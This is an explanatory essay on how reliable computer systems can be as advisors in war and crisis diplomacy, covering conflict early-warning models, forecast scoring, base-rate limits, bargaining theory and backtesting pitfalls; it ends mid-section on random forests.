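# How reliable could machine advisors be in war and crisis diplomacy?

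## Machine advisors, the questions put to them, and how forecasts are scored

A machine advisor is a computer system that informs decisions about force or diplomacy while a person keeps the formal authority to make them. Governments have used such systems since the Cold War, and they come in three kinds. Statistical models estimate the risk of conflict weeks, months or years ahead. Sensor systems warn of an attack already under way. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, answer questions and draft advice. A good record for one kind is hardly any evidence that another is reliable, because they work from different data and fail in different ways.

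### Three kinds of system

The oldest statistical systems are also the easiest to understand. Stephen Andriole and Judith Ayres Daly, of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, described one in Air Force Magazine (1979). Coders had turned New York Times reports since 1966 into 110,000 events, each with a sender, a type of action, a target and a date. After a user picked two countries, the program counted the friendly and hostile acts between them in a given month and calculated how many standard deviations each count lay from that pair's average. Then it compared the result with readings from before 27 earlier crises. If three out of four past readings between 8 and 11 had preceded a crisis within thirty days, a new reading in that range produced a probability of 0.75. For June 1978, the most hostile month between the United States and the Soviet Union in the year shown, the hostile-acts indicator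 stood at 0.48.

Twenty-seven crises provide weak support for a figure given to two decimal places. The method also assumes that the run-up to the next crisis will resemble the run-up to past ones. That assumption fails under nonstationarity, when the relation between the predictors and the outcome changes over time, so that patterns learned from the past stop holding.

Conflict early-warning systems are programmes that regularly estimate where political violence will begin, worsen or continue. J. David Singer founded the Correlates of War project at the University of Michigan in 1963 to compile data on wars since 1816. DARPA funded basic research on crisis warning from 1974 to 1976 and had demonstration software soon after, according to *Users Guide to the Early Warning and Monitoring System* (Davies and Bell, 1978). The State Failure Task Force followed in 1994 and later became the Political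 Instability Task Force, which the CIA manages, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *DARPA program to develop computer system to forecast wars* (Keller, 2007) reported that DARPA asked industry in February 2007 for ideas for an Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). The Office of Naval Research then funded ICEWS through 2013, according to the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics, and Ward (2012) wrote that its users were the staffs of the US combatant commands. *Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022) dates the European Union's system to 2014 and VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System of researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, to 2017. VIEWS has published its forecasts since July 2018 (Hegre, 2020). It forecasts monthly death counts 1 to 36 months ahead and the probability that violence will pass a set threshold, according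 to PRIO's *VIEWS* page.

Sensor systems give warning at a later stage than those programmes. The US Department of Defense's *Warning and Crisis Management* separates warning of a developing crisis, warning of war and warning of attack. It describes tactical warning, which begins only once the attack is on its way, as virtually no warning at all. The standard example of a sensor system is the American missile-warning network. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained how it worked in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, ground radars then tracked the object itself, and computers sent the results to four command posts. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine can take less.

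Early-warning satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so other sources of heat also trigger them. In 1979 duty officers held 78 conferences to assess detections of possible threats to North America, and none of the detections was an attack. A statistical model can learn from past wars, but there is no real case on which to test a system built to detect a nuclear strike.

Language models differ from both because they aren't built to answer one fixed question. A model of civil war can only produce a number for civil war. A language model can respond to "what does the other side want?" or "draft a reply to this ultimatum", and its answers are equally fluent whether or not they are well founded. This range makes it far more useful to an official with an unusual problem outside working hours, but also far harder to evaluate, because nobody can list in advance the questions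 it must get right.

### Five tasks, in rising order of delegation

Suppose two neighbours have troops on a disputed river and a third state wants to keep them from fighting. Its officials could ask a machine how many soldiers have arrived (collecting facts), whether anyone will die in a clash before the end of the month (forecasting events), whether a public warning would make a clash more likely (estimating an action's effects), or what their state should do (recommending an action). They could also let the machine send the warning and move the ships (carrying out the action).

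Each step delegates more to the machine than the one before, and the result is harder to check. Anyone can compare a reported fact with the record once it is available, and a forecast with what eventually happens. An estimate of an action's effect can never be fully checked, because if the third state issues its warning, no one can observe what would have happened without it, and vice versa. A forecast cannot replace such an estimate, because a 40% risk of war is compatible with a warning that would cut the risk to 10% and with one that would double it. A recommendation adds a judgement about which losses are worth bearing, and no later event can prove that judgement right. A machine that also acts without a person's approval is no longer an advisor.

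Most statistical models only forecast. Sensor systems collect facts about one kind of event very quickly. A language model will attempt the first four tasks in a single conversation, and it can attempt the last if it is connected to software tools.

The ambition to go beyond forecasting predates language models. Besides the warning system, Davies and Bell list a separate DARPA effort on "option-generation and action-selection aids" for managers of a crisis that had already begun. Andriole and Daly held that such systems should not eliminate human judgment. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in the missile-warning network of 1980, only trained personnel could direct any action in response to the data.

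### From news report to data

A conflict forecast predicts what coders will record. The main scholarly record comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. Its basic unit is the event, an incident at a given place and date in which an organised actor uses armed force and at least one person dies as a direct result. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes how coders find events. Every month they search the world's newswires for words such as "kill", "dead", "wounded" and "massacre", and read the results alongside BBC translations of local news and reports from other organisations. They then consult local media, NGOs and social media accounts to settle unclear cases. They give each event a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths.

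UCDP defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which armed force between two parties, at least one of them a government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict with at least 1,000 such deaths in a year counts as a war. A rebellion that kills 24 people in a year does not count as an active conflict that year, and its events enter the published event data only if fighting between the same two sides reaches 25 deaths in some other year. UCDP's coders make extra searches when a few more deaths would change the classification, so the classification of borderline cases depends partly on how thoroughly they search.

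The 25-death threshold also determines what a model can learn about onset, the start of armed conflict where there was none. It leaves out much of what diplomats mean by escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict or crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which a Soviet missile killed one American pilot, falls far below the threshold. Other collections are broader. The Correlates of War data on militarised disputes, for example, include confrontations in which no one died, according to Our World in Data.

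ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project, sets no minimum number of deaths for including an event. Its researchers use sources in over 75 languages, record protests and riots as well as battles, and publish every week. To work at this speed, coders follow set rules. When reports disagree, they enter the lowest figure. They record "dozens" of dead as 12, "hundreds" as 100, and a report that does not mention deaths as 0. If 12 people die over three days of fighting, they record four for each day. ACLED says fatality figures are typically the most biased and least accurate part of conflict reporting. UCDP's counts have a similar problem, and Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed UCDP's coders for *The underreported death toll of wars* to estimate how likely errors of different sizes are.

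In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested whether language models could code conflict events. They gave four small general-purpose models 1,000 ACLED events each from Nigeria and Cameroon to sort into six types. The models matched ACLED's label in 65% to 79% of Nigerian cases and 62% to 70% of Cameroonian ones. Two models that the researchers had trained further on 81,104 African events from ACLED reached 94% to 97%. Even these two treated the same tactics as legitimate more often when the state used them. The general-purpose models have only three to seven billion parameters, so the test doesn't show what the largest systems can do. It also measures agreement with ACLED, and a model trained on ACLED's labels learns its coding practices whether or not they are sound.

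### Scoring a forecast

Scoring starts from the base rate, which is how often an event occurs among all the cases in which it could have occurred. Uppsala University's *UCDP* release for 2025 counted 65 state-based conflicts, 13 of which were wars. Eight of the 65 were between states, the most in any year since 1946. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. If each of the eight conflicts involved one pair, the base rate in that record year was about 4 in 10,000.

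An invented example shows how the measures work. Suppose a model gives each of ten peaceful countries a probability that conflict will begin there within the year, while a rival forecaster gives every country a probability of 0. Conflict then breaks out in two of the countries, A and C.

| Country | Model's probability | Onset? | Model's squared error | Squared error of "no war anywhere" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
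| A | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | yes | 0.36 | 1 |
| D | 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0 |
| E | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0 |
| F to J | 0.1 each | no | 0.01 each | 0 |
| **Average of ten** | | | **0.094** | **0.2** |

The bottom row shows the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all forecasts.

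An official deciding where to send mediators needs a yes or a no, so somebody must choose a cut-off. If forecasts of 0.5 or above count as warnings, the model warns of A and B. Precision, the share of warnings that are followed by the event, is one in two. Recall, the share of events that the model warned of, is also one in two, because the model missed C. Specificity, the share of cases without the event in which the model gave no warning, is seven out of eight. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 adds a correct warning of C and no new false alarm. In real data, lowering the cut-off to catch more events nearly always produces more false alarms, and when the event is rare, most warnings will be false even from a good model.

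The ROC curve shows this trade-off at every cut-off. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) as the cut-off falls from 1 to 0. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen country with an onset had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen country without one. The two countries with onsets and eight without make 16 pairs. The model ranks 15 of them correctly and wrongly places B above C, so the area is 15/16, or about 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

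The area measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it does not. It does not measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the event occurs in about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30%. Halving every probability in the table leaves the area at 0.94 but worsens the Brier score to 0.114. A forecaster who gives all ten countries 0.2, the actual base rate, is perfectly calibrated on this set but does not discriminate between the countries, and has a Brier score of 0.16.

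So far the model wins comfortably. If we add 190 quiet countries to which both the model and its rival give 0, the Brier score for "no war anywhere" drops from 0.2 to 0.01. That looks excellent, and the forecast is right about 99% of countries, but its recall is still zero and it has no precision at all, since it never warned. The model's own figures also improve, with the area under the curve rising to 0.997, although its forecasts for the original countries are unchanged and it still misses C at the old cut-off. Precision and recall do not change. Worse, a forecaster who gives 0.5 to eight countries, both wars among them, and 0 to the other 192 also scores exactly 0.01. A foreign ministry would find that list of eight valuable, but its Brier score is no better than that of "no war anywhere".

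Real conflict data are also padded with easy cases. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports no deaths in 87% of country-months, and in as many as 99% of months in cells of roughly 55 by 55 kilometres. Always answering "no" to the question "will anyone die here this month?" would therefore score about 0.13 for countries and 0.01 for cells. For this reason, careful forecasters report their improvement over a simple reference forecast. Scores from different programmes are still seldom directly comparable, because the systems' key parameters vary considerably, as *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found.

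Yes-or-no scores also ignore the size of a war. For forecasts of death counts, VIEWS uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole spread of possible outcomes with the one that happened:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number of deaths, and 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. The score is the squared difference between F(x) and 1(x ≥ y), added up over all values of x. Lower is again better.

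Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts of deaths in a month, using a score where lower is better. The first gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101, while the second gives a 50% chance of none and a 50% chance of 120. If nobody dies, the first scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 and the second scores 0.5² × 120 = 30. If 101 people die, the first scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 and the second scores 30 again. Averaged over one month of each kind, the second forecast does better, scoring 30 against 41.41. With only these two kinds of month, it does better only if more than about 36% of them bring 101 deaths. If 87% of months had no deaths and the rest had 101, the first forecast would do better, averaging 11.5 against 30.

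Under the CRPS, a forecast of zero deaths everywhere incurs a penalty of one point per death. In the VIEWS data for 2018 to 2023, that penalty averaged 56.84 per country-month, which is the mean number of deaths. A few very large wars can account for most of that mean, so a model can score well on the CRPS by tracking those wars closely while missing every small war that begins.

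## Theory: why wars are hard to forecast and how sure advice must be

Mediators most need advance notice of wars in countries that are still at peace, but very few such wars begin in any one year. Because they are so rare, even a good model's warnings are mostly false, and the share of false warnings can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### Why most warnings are false

Suppose 150 countries are at peace and each has a 1% chance of war onset in the coming year, so war begins in 1.5 of them on average. A model with 80% recall correctly flags 1.2 of these. If its specificity is also 80%, it falsely flags 20% of the other 148.5 countries, or 29.7. Officials then receive about 31 warnings, of which 1.2 are correct, for a precision of just under 4%.

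With 95% specificity there are 7.4 false alarms, and precision rises to about 14%. For half the warnings to be right, specificity would have to reach 99.2%. The general formula, with b for the base rate, r for recall and s for specificity, is:

precision = rb / [rb + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

A warning with 4% precision is still informative, because a country that receives one has about four times the average risk. A country without a warning has a risk of 0.25%.

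Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, did the same calculation for a real model, which forecast civil wars a year ahead from the topics of nearly 700,000 news articles. The model caught almost 90% of outbreaks and gave false alarms in 20% of cases without one. Because a civil war began in roughly 2% of country-years, about one warning in 12 was correct. The model also used whether a smaller conflict was already under way, which makes the task easier than forecasting a first war.

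The base rate depends heavily on how recently a country was in conflict. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2019) put the risk of renewed violence in the next quarter above 30% just after a conflict ends, and below 1% after ten years of peace. If we apply the first model above, with 80% recall and 80% specificity, to countries with a 30% risk, its precision rises to 63%, though the model is unchanged. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know which countries were in the test.

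### How sure is sure enough

Whether 4% is good enough depends on what the official means to do about it. Take a preventive step that costs C and averts a share e of the loss L that a war would cause. If the probability of war is p, the step saves p × e × L on average, so it pays when

p > C/(eL)

A mediation mission might cost $10 million and avert a tenth of the damage from a $10 billion war. The mission is then worth sending if the chance of war is above 1%, so a 4% warning is more than enough. Missions to all 31 countries would cost about $310 million and avert $1.2 billion of damage on average, even though nearly 30 of them would go to places where no war was coming.

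A forceful step does harm when the warning is false. If B is the benefit when the warning is true and H the harm when it is false, the step pays when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, which gives

p > H/(H + B)

Suppose a pre-emptive strike would save 20,000 lives if the other side was about to attack, but would start a war that kills 80,000 people if it wasn't. An official would have to be more than 80% sure of an attack before ordering the strike. Strikes in response to all 31 warnings would save 24,000 lives and kill about 2.4 million people. The more specific model's 14% is also far below the threshold, and reaching 80% would take a specificity of 99.8%. So the forecast that justifies sending mediators doesn't justify a strike. If a mistake could mean nuclear war, the harm of a mistaken strike (H) might be 99 times the benefit of a correct one (B), and the threshold would be 99%. The American missile-warning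 alerts of 1979, none of which was a real attack, fell far short of that.

Many real measures fall between these two cases. A needless mediation mission could scare off investors or give a rebel group standing it had lacked. In the example above, about $30 million of such damage per false warning would cancel the gain.

*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an IMF working paper by Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024), contains a much fuller version of the preventive calculation. Its simulations assume that prevention costs $3 per person per year plus an amount that rises with expected deaths, and that a policy is 10% effective at shifting a country towards lower-risk stages. Under these assumptions, each dollar returned $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence. With returns that large, prevention could be worthwhile despite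 a great many false alarms. But the 10% is an assumption, and no forecast of war, however accurate, could show how effective a policy would be. The researchers consider the figure cautious because other estimates of the possible reduction in violence are close to 50%.

### What rival governments hide

War destroys lives and money that the two sides could have kept. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments don't simply agree on the likely result without fighting. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, works through a version of Fearon's example in which two states contest $100. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum in a war that costs each $20. War is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

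Fearon's two main answers were private information and commitment problems. A government knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to suffer, and has good reason to exaggerate both. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

A variation on the example shows how private information limits a forecaster. Suppose war still costs state A $20, but B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and only B knows it. B rejects any offer below $50 minus that cost. A could guarantee peace by offering $50, but it does better on average by offering $40 and running a 25% risk of war, since B will fight if its cost is below $10. A model with all of A's information can calculate the 25% exactly, but it can't determine whether this particular B will fight, however much computing it uses.

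Now suppose a satellite or a published index reveals to everyone whether B's cost is above or below $20. A's best offer becomes $30 if the cost is high and $50 if it is low. B accepts in both cases, and the risk of war falls to zero. The information now helps predict the terms of the settlement instead of the outbreak of war. Gartzke's central argument is that governments build whatever they can foresee into their offers, so only what they could not foresee can cause a war. Gartzke expected researchers to get good at anticipating crises, but to do little better than chance at predicting which ones become wars.

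The original proof wrongly had A aim its offer at the average opponent, which would make war as likely as peace. In the variation above, that offer would be $30, but A does better by offering $40. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War In the Error Term*, reported an error in the proof and concluded that large statistical tests of the theory would be harder than Gartzke had thought.

Gartzke's argument also assumes that governments' beliefs are right on average. If leaders regularly overrate their own armies, a model could learn to detect this and forecast better than they do. Commitment problems may also be easier to foresee than secrets, since a rival's growth is visible in its budgets and factories. Gartzke thought that commitment problems start few wars, but *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. If fighting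 mainly revealed hidden information, wars should become less intense as they went on, but in data for 1946 to 2008, a war was about as likely to intensify from one year to the next as to ease.

### How large a war becomes

Even an official who knows for certain that a war will start knows little about how many people it will kill. In the mid-twentieth century, Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars begin at random at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both claims on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and found the record consistent with them. Above 7,061 deaths, the probability of a war of size x is proportional to x^−1.53. This means that about 30% of the wars that pass any given size above that threshold also pass ten times that size, so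 of the wars with more than 7,000 deaths, roughly 30% pass 70,000, 9% pass 700,000 and 2.6% pass 7 million.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Its average never stabilizes, because a single new war can outweigh all the earlier ones. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a similarly heavy tail in 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. Since a war can't kill more people than are alive, the true average must be finite, and they used that limit to estimate it. For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties, scaled to today's population, the estimate was about twice the recorded average, because the largest possible wars haven't happened.

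If the true L is double the average of past wars, the threshold for mediation drops from 1% to 0.5%. The threshold for a strike could rise or fall, because the heavy tail applies both to the war the strike might start and to the war it might prevent.

*The Probability Conflation* (2023) adds that "a war" can mean 200 casualties or a million, and that small errors in probability can become huge errors in size. Under Clauset's exponent, a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of two about the chance of a very large war is wrong by a factor of 3.7 about the size of war that has a given chance.

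Wars remain hard to forecast after they begin. Clauset and Walter's team estimated that each further year of fighting carries a 10% risk that annual deaths will roughly double and a 1% risk that they will grow tenfold or more. They also simulated hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria. Most of the simulated death tolls lay between 1,000 and 1,000,000, a range too wide for planning hospitals or refugee camps.

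Heavy tails also make it hard to tell whether the risk of war has changed. From 1940 to 2003, a war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began about once every 12.8 years, compared with once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939. Many scholars call the later period the "long peace" and suspect a lasting change. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war stayed constant, and 62% of them contained a period at least as peaceful. The long peace would have to last about another century before it could be distinguished from chance. If the risk is constant, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

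Two newer papers offer some evidence of a real change. *Pi-Change* (2026) reports breaks in the record of combat deaths that support the idea of a long peace, though the researchers had set the algorithm to expect breaks near 1914 and 1939. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) draws on an analysis of 95 major interstate wars that also found a break. Clauset's test excludes only a dramatic shift, so these results conflict with it less than they seem to. A model builder still has to guess how far evidence from wars before 1945 applies to the present.

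### People react to forecasts

Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, compare forecasting political violence with forecasting earthquakes. One difference is that a forecast doesn't affect whether an earthquake happens, while governments and rebels can change their plans in response to one.

An adversary has the most obvious reason to do so. Gartzke notes that poker players who bet in a clear pattern reveal their hands, as does a government whose rival can read its preparations. Suppose a model has learned that fuel convoys precede attacks. A government planning an attack can move its fuel in small lots, while one with no such plan can send convoys to the border every summer until nobody takes the alarms seriously. If such tricks cut the recall of the 95%-specificity model to 40% and doubled its false alarms, its precision would fall from 14% back to 4%, and its score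 on past data would not show the drop.

Warnings can also prevent the wars they predict. Mueller and colleagues note, for example, that forecasts made just before governments adopted power-sharing agreements were systematically too pessimistic about the next 12 months. Imagine that a model correctly gives 20 countries a 40% risk of war, and mediators then cut that risk to 10%. Two wars break out instead of eight. The model's Brier score is 0.18, while a rival model that underestimated the original risk and forecast 10% everywhere would score a better 0.09. If engineers retrain the first model on these cases without recording the mediation, it will learn that the danger signs are harmless. A warning can also bring about the war it predicts, if one side mobilises because of it and the other mobilises in reply.

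Both kinds of reaction cause nonstationarity. So do changes unrelated to forecasting, such as when cheap drones let weak groups attack distant targets, an alliance dissolves, or a newswire closes its local bureau and coders find fewer of the deaths. Even a model that once fitted the data well will then become less accurate, and its builders may need years of new cases to notice.

### A forecast of war is not an estimate of what an action would do

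The share e in the mediation formula, like B and H in the strike formula, compares what happens if a state acts with what would happen if it didn't. But a forecasting model learns which things tend to occur together.

IMF lending shows how much forecasting violence can differ from knowing how to reduce it. Mueller and colleagues found that IMF programmes tend to occur where the risk of conflict is already high, so a forecaster could reasonably treat a new programme as a bad sign. After adjusting for this pattern, they estimated that programmes reduce the likelihood of violence by 1.5 to 4 percentage points on average. The IMF published the paper and one of its economists co-wrote it, so independent researchers should check the estimate. If the estimate is right, a machine advisor that recommended ending a programme because programmes coincide with violence would be giving advice that, if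 followed, would make violence more likely.

Causes can also be poor predictors. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* (2019), Blattman, Dube and colleagues forecast local violence in Colombia and Indonesia one year ahead. Data on natural disasters, elections and swings in rainfall and commodity prices barely improved the forecasts, although many causal studies link economic and political shocks to violence. The researchers suspect their data covered too few years for the models to learn from such shocks.

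An official who wants to know whether mediation works therefore needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of similar disputes with and without mediators. Better forecasts can make that comparison fairer by helping to match disputes that started with the same risk.

### What better models could change

War is far from random. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that conflicts recur over time and cluster in space, and that models that capture these patterns do particularly well even with few inputs. The competition's models also forecast changes in deaths over a period of months better than a baseline did. In Mueller and colleagues' data, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of remaining at very low risk in the next quarter. Schrodt (2018) noted that accuracy falls only slowly as the forecast window lengthens, which suggests that long-term conditions matter more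 than sudden triggers.

The scale of a forecast affects how much of this regularity a model can use. Cederman and Weidmann see substantial progress in the field but, as Blattman and colleagues summarise their view, forecasts for whole countries are unlikely to improve much because such wide areas and long periods involve too much complexity and chance. Blattman and colleagues hoped that smaller places would be easier to forecast. Their models identified the districts where violence was likely, but predicted poorly when it would break out. This only partly answers Gartzke, who expected forecasters to find the dangerous cases but doubted that they could say which ones would turn into war.

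Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, asked whether forecasts fail because models and data are weak, in which case forecasts should gradually improve, or because parts of conflict will always be unpredictable. Some of the limits above clearly come from weak models and data. Better data and methods can reduce false alarms in peaceful countries, and raising specificity from 80% to 95% would cut the 31 warnings in the first example to fewer than nine. Frequent retraining can shorten the time that a model relies on outdated patterns. If leaders make systematic mistakes, a model could learn those patterns too.

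A rival's hidden costs and intentions are mainly a problem of intelligence gathering. A sensor or a spy may reveal them, but the rival then has reason to hide them better. Forecasts of a war's size might narrow if models included the type of dispute and the allies involved, as Clauset and Walter's team propose. They would still be wide, because the size depends on decisions that nobody has made when the war begins.

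Better modelling helps least with events that have no precedent. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligent AI, and no past war closely matches that situation. Nuclear war between major powers has not happened in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear state in 1949, so a model can study crises and near misses but has no example of the war itself. If the yearly risk had been constant at 3.8%, or 32% over a decade, there would still have been a 5% chance of no such war in those 77 years. A yearly risk of one in a million also fits the record. Another hundred years without one would only lower the upper figure from 3.8% to 1.7%.

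## Tests of statistical models on past conflicts

Most evidence on conflict forecasting comes from backtests, in which researchers test a model on past events. To see how well a model would have forecast the wars of the 2010s, a researcher fits it to data from before 2010 and compares its forecasts for 2010 with what happened. The researcher then adds the 2010 data, refits the model, forecasts 2011, and repeats this for each year through 2019. This takes days instead of ten years, so there are far more backtests than long records of live forecasts.

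### How the future leaks into a test

A backtest is informative only if nothing from after the forecast date affects the forecast. The crudest way to break this rule is to split the data into training and test sets at random. If a war lasted from 1990 to 1999 and 1994 lands in the test set, a model trained on 1993 and 1995 will almost certainly get 1994 right, but a forecaster in 1993 would have had no data for 1995.

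Publication delays and revisions cause a subtler leak. A country's infant mortality rate for 2009 may first appear in 2011, and statisticians may revise it years later. A test that uses the revised figure to forecast 2010 relies on a number nobody had at the time. Hindsight can also affect the data, because experts who score a country's politics after a war has begun there may notice divisions they would have missed a year earlier.

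The hardest data leakage to prevent comes from researchers' own choices. They usually try many variables and keep the ones that work. Even if they then refit the model using only early years, they chose its variables knowing about the later wars.

### A model with four predictors

The best-known backtest comes from the Political Instability Task Force. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to forecast instability two years ahead in countries with more than 500,000 people. Their definition covered civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, and "adverse regime changes" such as a coup against an elected government or the collapse of a state. They found 141 episodes from 1955 to 2003, and one began in about 1.9% of country-years.

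Because there were so few events, the researchers used a method from medical research on rare diseases. For each onset, they randomly drew three stable countries from the same region as controls and compared data on all four countries from two years before the onset. For an African onset in 1969, for example, they used 1967 data on that country and on three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971. They had usable data for 117 onsets, which gave 351 controls. They drew the controls three times and got nearly the same results each time.

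They tested many variables and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring states had major armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated severely against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) were about 37 times as high in a partial democracy with bitter factional politics as in a full autocracy. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 13.5 to 101.

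James Vreeland argued in 2008 that coders had counted low-level violence as a sign of factional politics, so a model using their scores would partly be predicting violence from violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model. The effect of regime type and the model's overall accuracy stayed about the same. This makes Vreeland's explanation less likely, although the added measures may not cover exactly the violence the coders had in mind.

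The researchers set the cut-off so that the model had about the same error rate for onsets and controls. It then correctly classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of controls. But onsets made up a quarter of the sample, compared with about one in 50 country-years worldwide. In *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, King and Zeng (2001) had already criticised the Task Force's earlier models on this point. They found that the stated probabilities of state failure were too high and that the Task Force had exaggerated how well its models forecast.

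Goldstone and colleagues also tested their model on all eligible countries from 1995 to 2004. For each year they refitted it to earlier data and ranked the countries by risk. Counting the top fifth as warnings gives a direct comparison with the matched sample:

| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 468 | 1,246 |
| Share with an onset | 25% | 1.7% |
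| Recall | 80% | 86% |
| Specificity | 82% | 81% |
| Precision | 59% | 7% |
| Share classified correctly | 81% | 81% |
| Share correct if the forecast is always "stable" | 75% | 98% |

The number of controls the researchers draw hardly affects recall and specificity, but it does affect precision. In the wider test, the model caught 18 of 21 onsets and gave 233 false warnings, so about one warning in 14 was correct. Its overall accuracy was 81%. Always predicting stability would be less accurate than that in the matched sample but far more accurate in the real world.

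Sampling all the wars and only a few peaceful cases is still a sensible way to build a model. It can save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data, according to *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, provided that researchers correct for it afterwards. The usual correction for the probabilities is:

odds in the world = odds in the sample × [τ/(1 − τ)] / [q/(1 − q)]

Here τ is the share of cases in the world that have an onset, and q is the share in the sample. In the riskiest tenth of the matched sample, 87% of country-years led to instability. At the base rate of 1995 to 2004, the same scores would correspond to a risk of about 26%. When Goldstone and colleagues ranked all countries using corrected estimates, the riskiest tenth contained 14 of the 21 onsets, but only about 11% of the country-years in that tenth led to instability.

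The controls were also easier to classify than ordinary countries, because each had to remain stable for four years after the year of observation. This rule excluded countries that were about to become unstable, which a forecaster cannot know in advance. Specificity was about the same in the wider test, however, so the rule seems to have made little difference.

A more serious problem is that the researchers had chosen the four variables and five regime categories using data up to 2003. The test therefore shows that they could have estimated the model's coefficients in 1994, but not that they would have picked these variables then. Only four of the 21 onsets entered the data after they had built the model, and it predicted three of them. That is better than chance, but four cases are too few to distinguish a model that predicts 50% of onsets from one that predicts 90%. At least nine of the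 21 onsets were regime changes without a civil war, so the result is only partly about war.

### Significant variables can be useless for forecasting

The Task Force chose variables by how well they separated stable from unstable countries. Most conflict researchers had instead asked whether a variable was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce an association that strong. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argued that this practice had produced many significant results but little accurate guidance on where conflict would begin. They wanted researchers to routinely test models on data not used to fit them.

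An invented example shows how a statistically significant factor can still forecast poorly. Suppose that half of 7,000 country-years have oil, and that civil war begins in 2% of those with oil and 1% of those without. That makes 70 onsets against 35, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A researcher could fairly report that oil doubles the risk. But a forecast of war wherever there is oil would cover half of all country-years and miss a third of the wars, and 98% of its warnings would be false. The area under its ROC curve is only 0.58.

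Goldstone and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real variables. James Fearon and David Laitin had published a leading explanation of civil war in 2003, based on income, population, mountains, oil and other factors. A model using those variables correctly classified 69% of civil war onsets, compared with 81% for one using the Task Force's four predictors on the same data. Mountainous terrain stays the same from year to year, so it can help to explain which countries have wars but not when. The comparison favours the Task Force because it had searched these same data for the best predictors, while Fearon and Laitin had wanted to explain civil wars.

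The military's research programmes judged models by their forecasts from the start. Sean O'Brien, who managed ICEWS at DARPA, described in 2010 how rival teams built models to forecast rebellions, insurgencies, international crises and other events in countries in Asia and the Pacific. DARPA scored the forecasts on years later than those used to build the models. Those years were already over, so this was still a backtest, but when the sponsor sets the test, builders find it harder to adjust a model until it passes. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward, 2013) describes a monthly model that forecast six months ahead about as accurately as it reproduced the previous ten years. A model that had only memorised its data would have done much worse on the forecasts.

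### The random-forest dispute

Testing a model on separate data is also unreliable if researchers use those data to improve the model. In 2016 David Muchlinski and colleagues reported in *Political Analysis* that random forests forecast civil war onset much better than logistic regression, the standard method. A random forest builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a random part of the data, and combines their predictions. It can find thresholds and combinations that a simple regression misses, such as a fall in income that matters only in countries with weak governments.

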